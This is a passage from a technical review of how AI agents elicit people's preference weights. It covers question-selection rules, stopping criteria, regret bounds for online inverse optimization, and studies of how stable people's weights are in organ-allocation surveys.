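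Judging questions by their less helpful answer worked very badly. For example, if the traveller answers "Express or car?" with "express", minimax regret stays at 4, so the rule treats the question as useless, although the answer "car" would reduce regret to zero. When there are many unknowns, every available question can have an unhelpful answer like this, and the agent then stops asking. In simulated auctions for three goods, the bidding agent stopped within five queries in every run, with regret still as high as 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the probability-weighted average, guaranteed regret fell below 0.1 within 20 queries, and true regret was close to zero by then. With the plain average, guaranteed regret was still 0.18 after 40 queries, partly because that rule favoured questions whose most helpful answer was impossible.

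Wang and Boutilier also simulated flight bookings in which travellers cared about delays, missed connections, the journey to their hotel and the risk of losing their room. When the agent used a rough but sensible prior to choose what to ask, it found the best flight within four questions in every run.

Calculating the value of each candidate question can be slow, because the agent has to update its posterior and choose again for every possible answer. The calculation is manageable for short lists. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) uses it to decide which pairs of privacy trade-offs to show a decision-maker. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the exact calculation as impractical in general, and instead uses the question whose answer is expected to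 reveal the most about the person's preferences. It assumes that people fall into a few types, so it uses some questions to identify the type and others to refine the weights within it. A travel assistant might first find out whether somebody is travelling for work, then ask how much comfort they would give up for speed.

### Splitting the remaining probability in half

A rule that aims only to learn about the weights can ignore the options' utilities. For each candidate pair, the agent adds up the probability of all the weights under which the person would prefer the first option. It then asks about the pair whose total is closest to one half. If answers are always correct, each one removes about half the remaining probability. An error-free answer gives one bit of information if both replies were equally likely, and less otherwise.

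With a uniform prior, this rule also selects "Flight or sleeper?", but after that the rules can select different questions. Suppose the traveller picks the flight, so w is between 0.5 and 1. Under the halving rule, the assistant would next ask a question that divides the range at 0.75, such as whether the traveller would give up three points of comfort for one of speed. The answer gives a full bit of information, but it has no value for this booking because the assistant would book the flight either way. "Flight or express?" gives only half a bit, because the traveller will choose the flight again eight times in nine. It is still the better question, because one time in nine the traveller will choose the express and get a better trip.

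In the first stage of their method, Zilberstein and colleagues try to cut the set of remaining weights roughly in half with each question. Their program finds a central point in the set and invents two outcomes that a person with those weights would find equally good. The outcomes differ in the direction where the set seems widest, so the answer should divide it near the middle. Invented outcomes allow much finer cuts than real options, but the person has to judge outcomes that may never be available.

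*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) combines halving with a change to how the agent uses answers. Its method, AMPLe, estimates a user's weights from comparisons of a language model's responses. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every set of weights that agrees with the answer by 1 − γ, and the probability of every other set by γ, where γ is between 0 and 0.5. With γ = 0.1, this is the same update the travel assistant makes when answers are right 90% of the time.

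Oh and colleagues show that if the agent misjudges how reliable the person is, the more usual Bradley–Terry update can lead to the wrong weights, however many answers the agent collects. For example, a traveller with a w of 0.6 values the flight at 6 and the sleeper at 4.4. The version of the model used earlier predicts that they will pick the sleeper by mistake about 17% of the time. If they always pick the flight, a higher w fits their answers better, so the estimate drifts towards 1. AMPLe's update doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on how much better one option is than the other.

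The researchers tested AMPLe with simulated users of a chatbot and two summarization tools. Their program chose the personalized response that best suited each user's estimated weights. AMPLe's responses won 76% of comparisons against the same update with randomly chosen questions, and 84% against the halving rule with the Bradley–Terry update. With the Bradley–Terry update, the halving rule did no better than random questions, winning 48% of comparisons, so good questions evidently help little if the agent draws the wrong conclusions from the answers.

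AMPLe still performed well when 10% to 20% of answers were wrong. With four objectives instead of three, it needed about 20 answers from error-free users and 40 from less reliable ones. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the same weights in every situation, and that they have not proved how quickly it learns.

Another weakness of AMPLe's rule is that it can select pairs of nearly equal worth, as long as the remaining weights don't all rank the two options the same way. Real people may come close to guessing on such questions, so the agent would learn less than it expects.

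### Letting a language model choose

A language model can write its own questions, but it may not pick useful ones. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, found that GPT-4 asked relevant questions that often revealed little. They therefore had it propose eight yes-or-no questions and used a separate calculation to choose between them:

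1. For each question and each product on a list, GPT-4 judged which answer would fit a shopper who wanted that product.
2. The program worked out how much uncertainty each question would leave on average, and asked the one that would leave least.
3. After the answer, it ruled out the products that didn't fit and started again.

With ten equally likely products, three questions that each split the list evenly would leave only one or two. On 150 shopping tasks, three questions chosen this way led to better purchases than four that GPT-4 chose on its own, whether or not it was prompted to think first. But GPT-4 also played the shopper, so it probably predicted the answers more accurately than it would for real people.

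Models have improved greatly since then, but the choice of model still affects what the agent asks. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulates long series of questions to study how each model's preferences about what to find out shape the series. The simulation leaves out the wording of questions and answers to isolate this effect, so it can't show whether people would find the questions clear. But it suggests that designers should test how an agent chooses topics as well as how well it converses.

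### When to stop asking

Suppose each question lowers the person's utility by c points because it takes time and is annoying. If the agent asks one more question q and then acts, the person's expected net gain is EVOI(q) − c. The agent should therefore ask the best question if its EVOI is above c. In the travel example with error-free answers, "Flight or sleeper?" has an EVOI of 1.5, and the best second question has an average EVOI of about 0.03. If c is 0.1, the assistant should ask only "Flight or sleeper?" and then book.

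There is also a limit on what any series of questions can be worth, since it can't do better than reveal w exactly. The value of knowing w is

E[max over y of u(y, w)] − max over x of E[u(x, w)] = min over x of E[regret(x, w)]

The right-hand side is the expected regret of the option the agent would choose now. If it is below c, no further question is worth asking. Expected regret is never higher than maximum regret, so the agent can also stop if minimax regret is below c, whatever its prior.

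An agent without a prior can instead stop asking questions once minimax regret falls to a set limit. The travel assistant needs one question if the limit is 0.5 and two if it is zero. In the second question, it asks the traveller to choose between the express and the option they picked first, and it can then identify the best option.

When a decision has several stages, each stage needs a stricter limit on regret, because the losses can add up. Benabbou and Perny (2017), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, work backwards from the last decision. If a person may face up to η decisions and the total regret must not exceed δ, their program asks questions at each stage until the minimax regret there is at most δ/η.

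Judging questions one at a time can make an agent stop asking too early. In the earlier example, 95% of travellers have a w of 0.2, 5% have a w of 0.8, and answers are right 90% of the time. The assistant books the sleeper unless it hears twice that the traveller prefers the flight. The first question alone therefore has a value of zero, and an assistant that looks only one question ahead would never ask it. But asking once, and again if the first answer is the flight, is worth about 0.15 and usually takes only one question. Wang and Boutilier recognize the general problem but still look only one question ahead, because planning a whole series takes much more computation.

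Some methods stop asking questions when they are learning little, regardless of how useful the information would be. *VISTA* (2026) infers a person's values from a few survey answers and uses them to steer a language model. It stops when the most informative remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the best first question was expected to reveal. The designers therefore don't have to decide how much people's time is worth. However, if the first question hardly mattered, the program could keep asking others that matter just as little.

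*QUIVER* (2026) does take costs into account, and weighs asking about preferences against testing another candidate solution. But it scores a question by how much uncertainty the answer removes, and a test by how much utility it is expected to add. The paper treats both as measures of decision quality, though the same reduction in uncertainty can be worth a lot or nothing, as the traveller's second question showed.

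### Learning the weights or only making the decision

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should try to learn a person's weights or only enough to make the current decision. The experiments on random MDPs give good reason to learn less, because the agent found the best policy while two-thirds of its uncertainty remained. Benabbou and Perny take the same view, and mix questions with planning so that the agent asks only about outcomes that could still affect its choice. In simulated problems with 2⁵¹¹ possible policies, their program needed about 23 questions to bring regret below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

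Asking questions during planning mainly saved computing time. On smaller problems, the researchers compared this approach with a method that worked out every policy that could be best before asking any questions. That method needed about 9 questions instead of 20, but took 12 minutes instead of about a second. An agent that asks while it is still planning may ask about choices that its final policy never reaches.

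Zilberstein and colleagues want to learn the weights themselves because, they argue, a regret bound for one set of options "does not generally transfer to another". The options for allocating donor hearts will change with the patients, the supply of organs and medical practice. The designers also need to combine many people's weights.

In the travel example, the assistant can book the flight with a maximum regret of 0.5 after the traveller picks it over the sleeper. If the railway improved the express so that it scored 8 for speed and still 5 for comfort, the express would be worth 6.5 at w = 0.5 and the flight only 5. The flight's maximum regret would then be 1.5, and no other option would have a lower one.

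The assistant would be safer if it learned w more precisely. Four questions that each halve the range of w, answered without error, would narrow it to a width of 1/16. If the assistant then used the midpoint, each weight would be off by at most 1/32. The traveller would lose at most 2/32 × 10 ≈ 0.63, by the earlier bound for slightly wrong weights. This limit holds for any list of trips scored from 0 to 10, but reaching it takes three more questions than the original booking needed.

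The two aims coincide if the agent guards against every possible list of options. Zilberstein and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares sum to 1, and let the options be all outcomes with non-negative scores whose squares also sum to 1. The best outcome for someone with weights v is then v itself, with a utility of 1. If the agent's estimate is w, its regret is

1 − (w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ) = ½ × [(w₁ − v₁)² + … + (wₘ − vₘ)²]

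So the regret is small only if the estimated weights are accurate. In simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues, their method reached a given accuracy with fewer questions than a minimax regret method. The comparison is fair for their purpose, but it doesn't show which method would choose better from a fixed list.

The objection is weaker when the agent can ask the person again. The traveller's first answer still counts after the express improves, and one more question, "Flight or improved express?", would reduce the assistant's regret to zero. An assistant making a single booking can reasonably ask only what that booking requires. The designers of a transplant policy can't bring their participants back every time the options change, so they have good reason to ask more at the start.

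An agent that expects to make many similar decisions could choose questions that help with those decisions as a group. *VISTA* chooses survey questions by how much they should help predict a person's answers to a set of target questions, instead of trying to learn everything about the person's values. A travel assistant could similarly choose the questions that would help most, on average, across the kinds of trip its user is likely to book.

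## How many questions are needed and how much loss can be guaranteed

Minimax regret limits how much a person can lose on the current decision, but not how many questions the agent asks first or how much the person loses over years of decisions. Researchers have proved separate bounds for the number of questions and the total loss. The bounds on questions assume that the agent chooses what to ask, while the bounds on total loss let it learn from the person's own choices.

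### Counting questions

With two objectives, w is the only unknown. If each question halves the range of possible values and every answer is correct, the agent can estimate w to within 0.01 after six answers and within 0.001 after nine. An accuracy of ε takes roughly log₂(1/ε) questions.

A counting argument gives the minimum number of questions for d objectives. The agent has to distinguish between weight settings that lie at least ε apart, and the number of these grows like (1/ε)^(d−1). If the person can answer "the first", "the second" or "too close to call", q questions have at most 3^q possible sets of answers. The agent therefore needs at least about (d − 1) × log(1/ε) / log 3 questions. Zilberstein and colleagues state this lower bound as d log(1/ε), up to a constant factor. It holds no matter how the agent chooses its questions.

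A simple method comes close to this minimum. The agent takes one objective as a reference and finds the trade-off between it and each of the others by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The errors from these searches add up, so each search has to be about d times more precise than if it were the only one. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik proved in 2024 that this kind of binary search needs on the order of d log(d/ε) questions. For example, with six objectives and an ε of 0.05, the agent runs five searches of seven questions each, or 35 in total.

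Counting also shows why the number of questions can grow exponentially with d when utility is not linear. With 20 objectives, there are 184,756 ways for an outcome to do well on exactly ten of them. None of these outcomes beats another on every objective, so a person could like any collection of them and dislike the rest. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that, for two people who each either like or dislike any given outcome, finding an outcome that pleases as many of them as possible can take an exponential amount of information.

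### Fast methods and noisy answers

A method with a good worst-case bound isn't always the best in practice. Zilberstein and colleagues compared several methods in simulations with six objectives, randomly drawn weights and a limit of 250 questions.

The cutting-plane method, in which each question is meant to halve the set of remaining weights, used up to about 50 questions. At any point it gives a limit on how far off its estimate might be, but nobody has proved a limit on how many questions it needs, and it can stall when the target accuracy is high.

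A second method, sieving, does have such a limit. It starts with a long list of candidates, one of which must be close to the person's true weights. In each round, the person's comparisons put a random sample of the candidates in order, and the program removes every candidate that this order rules out. On average, it removes at least half of the remaining list each round. The limit is of order d² log²(1/ε), times a smaller factor. In the simulations, sieving needed over 100 questions at high accuracy.

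The researchers therefore start with cutting planes and finish with sieving. This hybrid has a limit similar to the one for sieving. It needed fewer questions than either method alone and about as many as the binary search. Random questioning did not reach the target accuracy within 250 questions.

The binary search lost its advantage when answers were noisy. The researchers added a random error of up to δ to the utility of one option in each comparison. As δ grew, the binary search's estimates got worse faster than those of any other method, and the hybrid's error was 30% lower. The binary search probably did worse because it never revisits the half of the range it has discarded, so it can't undo a wrong answer.

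Even the better methods lost a lot of accuracy. With a δ of 0.1, the hybrid's estimate could be almost 0.35 away from the true weights, with each set of weights scaled so that its squares sum to 1. By the regret formula in the previous section, the person could lose about 6% of the best achievable utility with an error of 0.35, compared with about 0.1% with an error of 0.05.

### Solving for the weights from policy comparisons

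In an MDP, the agent can design the policies that it asks about. Shao and colleagues use this to turn a person's answers into equations for the weights:

1. For each objective, compute the policy that scores highest on it. Ask the person to compare these policies, and keep their favourite as the benchmark.
2. Without asking anything, add policies until no policy's list of scores is a weighted combination of the others', and every other policy's list is. With d objectives, this basis never needs more than d policies.
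3. For each other policy in the basis, find the ratio of its worth to the benchmark's. To do this, ask the person to compare one of the two with a gamble between the other and doing nothing, and adjust the odds until they are indifferent.
4. Each ratio gives one equation. Solve the equations together with the condition that the weights sum to 1, then compute the best policy for those weights.

Suppose a traveller has a w of 0.6, which the assistant doesn't know. The flight is best on speed and the sleeper on comfort. The traveller prefers the flight, which is worth 6 to them, so it becomes the benchmark. The sleeper is worth 4.4. The assistant asks whether they would rather have the sleeper for certain or a 50% chance of the flight and otherwise no trip. If no trip is worth zero, the gamble is worth 3, so they choose the sleeper. At 75% the gamble is worth 4.5, and a traveller who can't distinguish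 options within 0.2 points of each other calls it a tie. The sleeper is therefore worth about three-quarters of the flight:

8 − 6w = 0.75 × 10w

This gives a w of 0.59 after three questions.

The benchmark has to be worth a fair amount to the person. Because they can't notice small differences, each ratio has some error, and that error grows as the benchmark's worth shrinks. The flight is worth close to nothing to someone who cares almost only about comfort, so comparing everything with the flight would reveal little.

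The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. An agent with many users can reuse the work in step 2, because people with the same benchmark have the same basis, and there are at most d possible benchmarks.

The method assumes that the agent knows the MDP or has estimated it well. As with standard gambles, a person's caution about risk would distort the answers.

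People also need to understand the policies they compare. Shao and colleagues show that a weighted list of at most d + 1 journeys can match any policy's average scores. A person could then compare a subway ride to the airport that always takes an hour with a drive that takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours otherwise. One journey per policy wouldn't be enough, because it couldn't show that a policy is sometimes excellent and sometimes awful.

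### Learning from what the person chooses

Someone who uses the same assistant for years may never want to answer a list of questions, but their bookings also carry information. In online inverse linear optimization, the agent works backwards from a person's choices to their weights. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent sees the available options and recommends one.
2. The person shows which option they would choose.
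3. The agent updates its estimate of the weights.

*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent to a junior doctor who watches a senior physician choose treatments but never hears how the physician weighs benefits against side effects.

If the person chooses xₜ in round t and the agent had recommended zₜ, the total loss over T rounds is

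[u(x₁, w) − u(z₁, w)] + … + [u(x_T, w) − u(z_T, w)]

Regret is the total utility that the person would have lost by accepting every recommendation. The agent never learns how much utility any single recommendation would have lost. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, explain why researchers measure this loss rather than the error in the weights. If a weight never affects which option is best, the person's choices can't reveal it, but getting it wrong also causes no loss.

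With two objectives, it's fairly easy to keep the total loss finite. Suppose the assistant tracks the range of w that fits the traveller's past choices and always recommends the option that is best at the midpoint of that range. On the first trip the midpoint is 0.5, so it recommends the express. A traveller with a w of 0.6 books the flight instead, which is worth 0.4 more to them. From that choice, the assistant learns that w is at least 5/9.

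Whenever the traveller chooses something else, the two options have equal scores at some value of w between the midpoint and the true w. The new range lies beyond that value, so it is at most half as long as the old one. With scores from 0 to 10, the gap between two options changes by at most 20 points as w goes from 0 to 1. The true w is at most half the old range away from the midpoint, so the loss on that trip is at most 10 times the length of the old range. The total loss therefore cannot exceed 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points, however many trips the traveller takes and whatever options each trip offers.

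This argument fails with more objectives. A choice can halve the feasible set but leave it just as long in another direction, like splitting a stick lengthwise. Later lists of options can then expose the directions in which the agent is still unsure.

### From √T to √d

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced the online problem in 2017 and proved a bound of order √T on the total loss over T decisions. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach, in which after each choice the agent moves its weights a small step in the direction of the chosen option's scores minus the recommended option's. If it recommends the flight and the traveller books the express, the difference is −4 on speed and +5 on comfort, so the agent lowers its weight on speed and raises its weight on comfort. The average loss per decision shrinks towards zero, but the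 bound on the total keeps growing.

In 2021, Gollapudi and colleagues reached a loss bound of order d log T by tracking the set of weights that fit the person's choices and using its centre. Going from 100 decisions to 10,000 multiplies √T by ten but only doubles log T. However, each choice adds a constraint to the set, so the calculation slows over time. Sakaue and colleagues achieved the same bound with computation per decision that doesn't grow with T.

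Gollapudi and colleagues also proved a bound that didn't depend on T, but it grew faster than exponentially with d. Whether a finite bound could grow only moderately with d remained open until 2026.

Oki and Sakaue bound the agent's total loss for problems with a special structure, such as choosing three extras from a list of ten. If a traveller picks breakfast when they could have swapped it for parking, breakfast must be worth at least as much to them as parking. In the simplest version of the method, the agent collects these pairwise rankings and recommends a set that agrees with them all. Every wrong recommendation reveals at least one new ranking, and ten extras form 45 pairs, so the agent can make at most 45 mistakes. A more refined version has a total loss of order d log d, where d is the number of extras on the list.

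Results for arbitrary options followed within months. In August 2026 Dewasurendra proved a bound of order d, but the method needs an enormous amount of computation. Cai and colleagues then reached the same order with a fast method. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the bound to order √d, and *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) reached that bound with a practical amount of computation.

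| Work | Date | Order of total loss | Computation per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues | 2017 | √T | Low |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | 2021 | d log T | Grows quickly with T |
| Sakaue and colleagues | 2025 | d log T | Low |
| Dewasurendra | August 2026 | d | Enormous |
| Cai and colleagues | September 2026 | d | Low |
| Sakaue | September 2026 | √d | No practical limit proved |
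| Gupta and colleagues | October 2026 | √d | Moderate, can grow as slowly as log T |

AI systems built on Google's Gemini models found the proofs in the papers by Cai and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues also verified their results in the proof-checking language Lean.

The constants in these bounds matter as much as how fast the bounds grow with the number of objectives, d. The bounds scale the weights and the options so that the squares of their entries sum to at most 1, so one recommendation can lose at most 2. Sakaue's bound on the total loss is 2²¹ × √d. With four objectives that is about 4.2 million, so it guarantees nothing in the first two million decisions. The bound from Gupta and colleagues is less than 13√d, or 26 with four objectives, which equals the loss from 13 of the worst possible mistakes. The bound from Cai and colleagues equals the loss from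 about 42 such mistakes.

No method can guarantee a total loss of lower order than √d under this scaling. Suppose the weight on each objective is either 1/√d or −1/√d, with equal probability. In each of d rounds, the agent must choose between an option that scores +1 on a new objective and one that scores −1. It has no information about the sign of that objective's weight, so on average it is wrong half the time, and it loses 2/√d each time it is wrong. Its expected total loss is d × ½ × 2/√d = √d.

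This example needs weights that can be negative. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) proves that the total loss is only of order log(d + 1) when the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, as in the travel example. For 100 objectives, this gives 4.6 instead of 10, ignoring constants.

### How the total stays finite

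The algorithm from Cai and colleagues is the easiest to follow. It keeps an estimate of the weights and a record of how much it has learned in each direction, such as "less speed, more comfort". When the person rejects a recommendation, it does three things:

1. It subtracts the recommended option's scores from the chosen option's, which gives the direction of the correction.
2. It adds to its record for that direction.
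3. It moves the estimate, with long steps in directions where it has learned little and short steps where it has learned a lot.

Let rₜ measure the mistake in round t, scaled so that the loss is at most 2rₜ. Let sₜ be large if the direction is new to the algorithm and small if it is familiar. Dₜ is the distance between the estimate and the true weights, and it counts errors in familiar directions more heavily. With a suitable constant α for the step size, Cai and colleagues prove that

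Dₜ₊₁² ≤ Dₜ² − αrₜ + α²sₜ²

A large mistake therefore brings the estimate much closer to the truth, and the last term allows for overshooting. Adding up all the rounds gives

r₁ + … + r_T ≤ D₁²/α + α(s₁² + … + s_T²)

The total loss is finite if the sum in the last brackets is finite. Suppose there is only one direction to learn. Earlier methods add the same amount to the record each time, so sₜ² shrinks like 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like log T. Cai and colleagues divide each addition by sₜ, so the additions get larger as the direction becomes better known. Then sₜ² shrinks like 1/t², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, which removes log T from the bound. With d directions, the right step sizes give a total of order d.

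These additions are permanent, and each one increases D because errors in its direction count for more afterwards. The algorithm therefore has to keep them small, which makes its bound larger than necessary by a factor of √d. Gupta and colleagues make larger additions but delete each one when the estimate has moved far enough in its direction. For example, evidence that the weight on comfort was too low is of little use once that weight has risen a lot. Without the deletions, the steps could shrink so fast that the estimate never reached the true weights.

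### When the person makes mistakes

The bounds above assume that the person always shows the best option for their weights. Cai and colleagues assume slightly less, only that the person's choice is at least as good for them as the recommendation. The loss then measures how far the agent falls short of the person's own choices.

Even that can fail if the traveller clicks on the wrong train. Let C be the total amount by which the person's choices are worse for them than the recommendations they reject. Cai and colleagues prove a bound of order d + C, but the designer has to give the algorithm an upper limit on C in advance. Gupta and colleagues' method achieves order √d + C without needing that limit. Oki and Sakaue instead count the mistaken choices, and their bound grows in proportion to the count. Their agent detects a mistake when the rankings form a circle, such as breakfast above parking,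 parking above late checkout, and late checkout above breakfast. It then discards what it has learned and starts again.

Sakaue's November 2026 result is the strongest for a person who often chooses slightly badly. If D is the total utility that the person gives up compared with their best options, the agent's loss relative to the person's own choices is of order

√d + d^(1/4) × √D

With non-negative weights that sum to 1, the bound is of order log(d + 1) + √(D log(d + 1)). The agent doesn't need to know D. But if the traveller loses a little on every trip, D grows in proportion to T, and the bound is again of order √T.

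Random mistakes do less damage. Sakaue also studies a problem in which the agent guesses what an option is worth and the person says whether the guess is too high or too low. If each answer is right with probability (1 + κ)/2, the total expected error is of order √d/κ², however many rounds there are, and no method can do better in general. The 1/κ² factor makes the bound about 1.6 times as large as with perfect answers when 90% of answers are right, and 25 times as large when only 60% are.

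A harder problem arises when a traveller accepts whatever the assistant suggests to save time, because the assistant sees no disagreement and learns nothing. The senior physician has to choose a treatment anyway, so the junior can learn without adding to the senior's work, but a person who has to check every list of trips gets little help from an agent. None of the bounds includes the effort of checking in the loss.

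### When the model is wrong

Linear utility matters here too. The car is the best option for the traveller who judges a trip by its worse score, but no weights would lead the agent to recommend it. By that traveller's measure, each recommendation of the express loses 0.2 points and each recommendation of the sleeper loses 3.2, however often they correct the agent.

The bounds also assume that the weights never change. Cai and colleagues point out that their algorithm's steps shrink so quickly that its estimate can move only a limited distance in total. They raise this as a problem when feedback is mistaken, but it would presumably also stop the algorithm from keeping up with a traveller whose priorities shift after years of bookings.

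Finally, *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows how each option scores. The agent learns the scores by trying options, while users state their priorities in requests such as "cheap and clean hotel". The paper proves that an agent that learns the weights only from such statements can lose an amount that grows in proportion to T, the number of rounds, so its average loss per round may never approach zero.

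In Cao and colleagues' model, the chance that a user names one objective before another depends only on the difference between the two weights. A user with weights of 2 on speed and 1 on comfort is therefore as likely to make a given statement as a user with weights of 6 and 5. But the flight is better for the first user, by 20 to 17, and the express is better for the second, by 61 to 60. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 would settle this case, but only if the agent also knew how closely people's statements follow their weights. Cao and colleagues instead let the agent observe how much utility each chosen option gave the user. This feedback provides the information missing from the statements, and the agent learns faster from both together than from the feedback alone.

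## How well people's weights can be elicited

The methods so far assume that people have weights and that their answers reveal them. Zilberstein and colleagues relied on this assumption when they asked people how the United States should allocate donor hearts. But when other researchers asked people the same question on different days, or asked for the same weights in different ways, they often got different answers.

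### The heart transplant study

Surveys about organ allocation usually ask which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people to compare the results of two national policies. In one comparison, the second policy meant 692 fewer deaths a year than the first among patients waiting for a heart, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. The researchers argue that people should choose the goals and software should then work out which patients to prioritize.

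Of the 48 people who started the survey, 26 finished it. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, about 40 on average, followed by ten random questions that tested the result. The other 22 gave up after 8.3 questions on average. Those who finished may have had clearer views or more patience.

| Objective | Scale | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
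| One-year survival among patients without a transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Distance a heart travels (less is better) | 0 to 1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

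Each weight is the value of moving an objective from the worst end of its scale to the best. One extra life year per heart is worth 0.37/17 on average, and one percentage point of survival is worth 0.28/50, so a life year is worth about 3.9 percentage points of survival.

The standard deviations show how much the participants disagreed. For the weight on patients who are hard to match, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Since weights can't be negative, this suggests that a few people cared a lot about this objective and most cared little.

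Weights fitted to each person predicted 75.8% of test answers exactly. That score counts a "too close to call" answer as correctly predicted only if the two options have exactly equal utilities. Excluding those answers raises it to 80.0%. The score for all test answers is 91.2% if a prediction also counts as correct when the rejected option's utility is higher by at most 0.1. That margin is generous, because the policy the researchers eventually produced beats current practice by only 0.13 on the average weights.

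Thirteen participants also explained some of their answers in writing. For them, linear weights predicted 82.3% of the test answers. The best language-model method, which used both the explanations and the fitted weights, predicted 79.2%; without the weights, the best score was 73.1%. Linear weights got only four more answers right out of 130 than the best language-model method, which is too few to show that they are better, but the results do show that the explanations added little that the models could use.

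### From weights to an allocation policy

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a policy on data from January to March 2019. A program first computed the best allocation for those months, given in advance which hearts and patients would arrive. A neural network was then trained to imitate that allocation without that information. The table shows how this policy and three others performed in a simulation of April to December 2019. The life-years rule gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

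| Result | Current practice | Life-years rule | Optimized policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
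| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimized policy achieved 0.95 of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 0.66 for current practice. It did better than current practice on every objective except distance. However, the life-years rule, which ignores the other five objectives, reached 0.92. About nine-tenths of the optimized policy's gain over current practice comes from life years, so weights that were much rougher would have produced most of the benefit. The detailed weights mainly helped patients from disadvantaged communities and those who are hard to match.

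The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates, so their views may differ from those of patients, surgeons or donors' families. Averaging again assumes a common unit of utility, and it hides the participants' disagreements. Someone who cares mostly about hard-to-match patients gets a policy that gives those patients a tenth of the weight. The results also come from a simulator, which estimates life years with statistical models because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a different heart.

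### Asking the same question twice

The transplant study surveyed each person only once, so it can't show whether they would have given the same answers a week later. Two studies of kidney allocation repeated their questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people 60 pairs of hypothetical patients per session and asked them to choose one patient from each pair, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session.

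In the larger of two experiments, which recruited 82 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time on pairs that divided the group. Careless clicks probably explain little of the inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

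Both studies support a noise model like Bradley–Terry over one with a fixed error rate. They also strengthen the earlier concern about comparing nearly tied options, which methods that halve the set of possible weights often do. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time has only about a 22% chance of doing so on all ten of ten independent questions.

This inconsistency does little harm to a single booking, because a traveller who wavers between two trips usually values them almost equally. It matters more if the agent reuses the weights for other decisions, where the same error could lead it to choose a bad option over a good one.

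People's weights may also change over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that the models agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew. Noise could explain part of this, since models fitted to inconsistent answers will differ even if the person hasn't changed. But for the least consistent participants, a model trained on one session usually made more mistakes the further ahead it predicted. Constant noise wouldn't cause that pattern, because it would make predictions about equally poor for every later session.

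Some changes in a person's weights are worth keeping. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while reasoning about it. One had decided that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant.

An agent should follow a change in a person's views but ignore the effects of tiredness, and choices alone may not separate the two. In Keswani and colleagues' study, many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features over time, either because they had settled their views or because they wanted to save effort. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. Giving recent answers more weight helps only if those answers are better.

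### Weights that ignore the range of outcomes

When each scale runs from the worst available option to the best, an objective on which the options hardly differ should get a low weight, like safety in the earlier example of the family buying a car. But people asked how important an objective is tend to say how important it is in general, even when the options hardly differ on it.

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) tested this in two experiments with three ways of asking:

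- **Direct ratings** ask how important each objective is.
- **Swing weights** ask how much it matters to go from the worst outcome to the best on each objective.
- **Trade-off questions** ask how much of one objective the person would give up for more of another.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) compares results on how fully people adjust their weights to an attribute's range, using an index from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (full adjustment). Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78.

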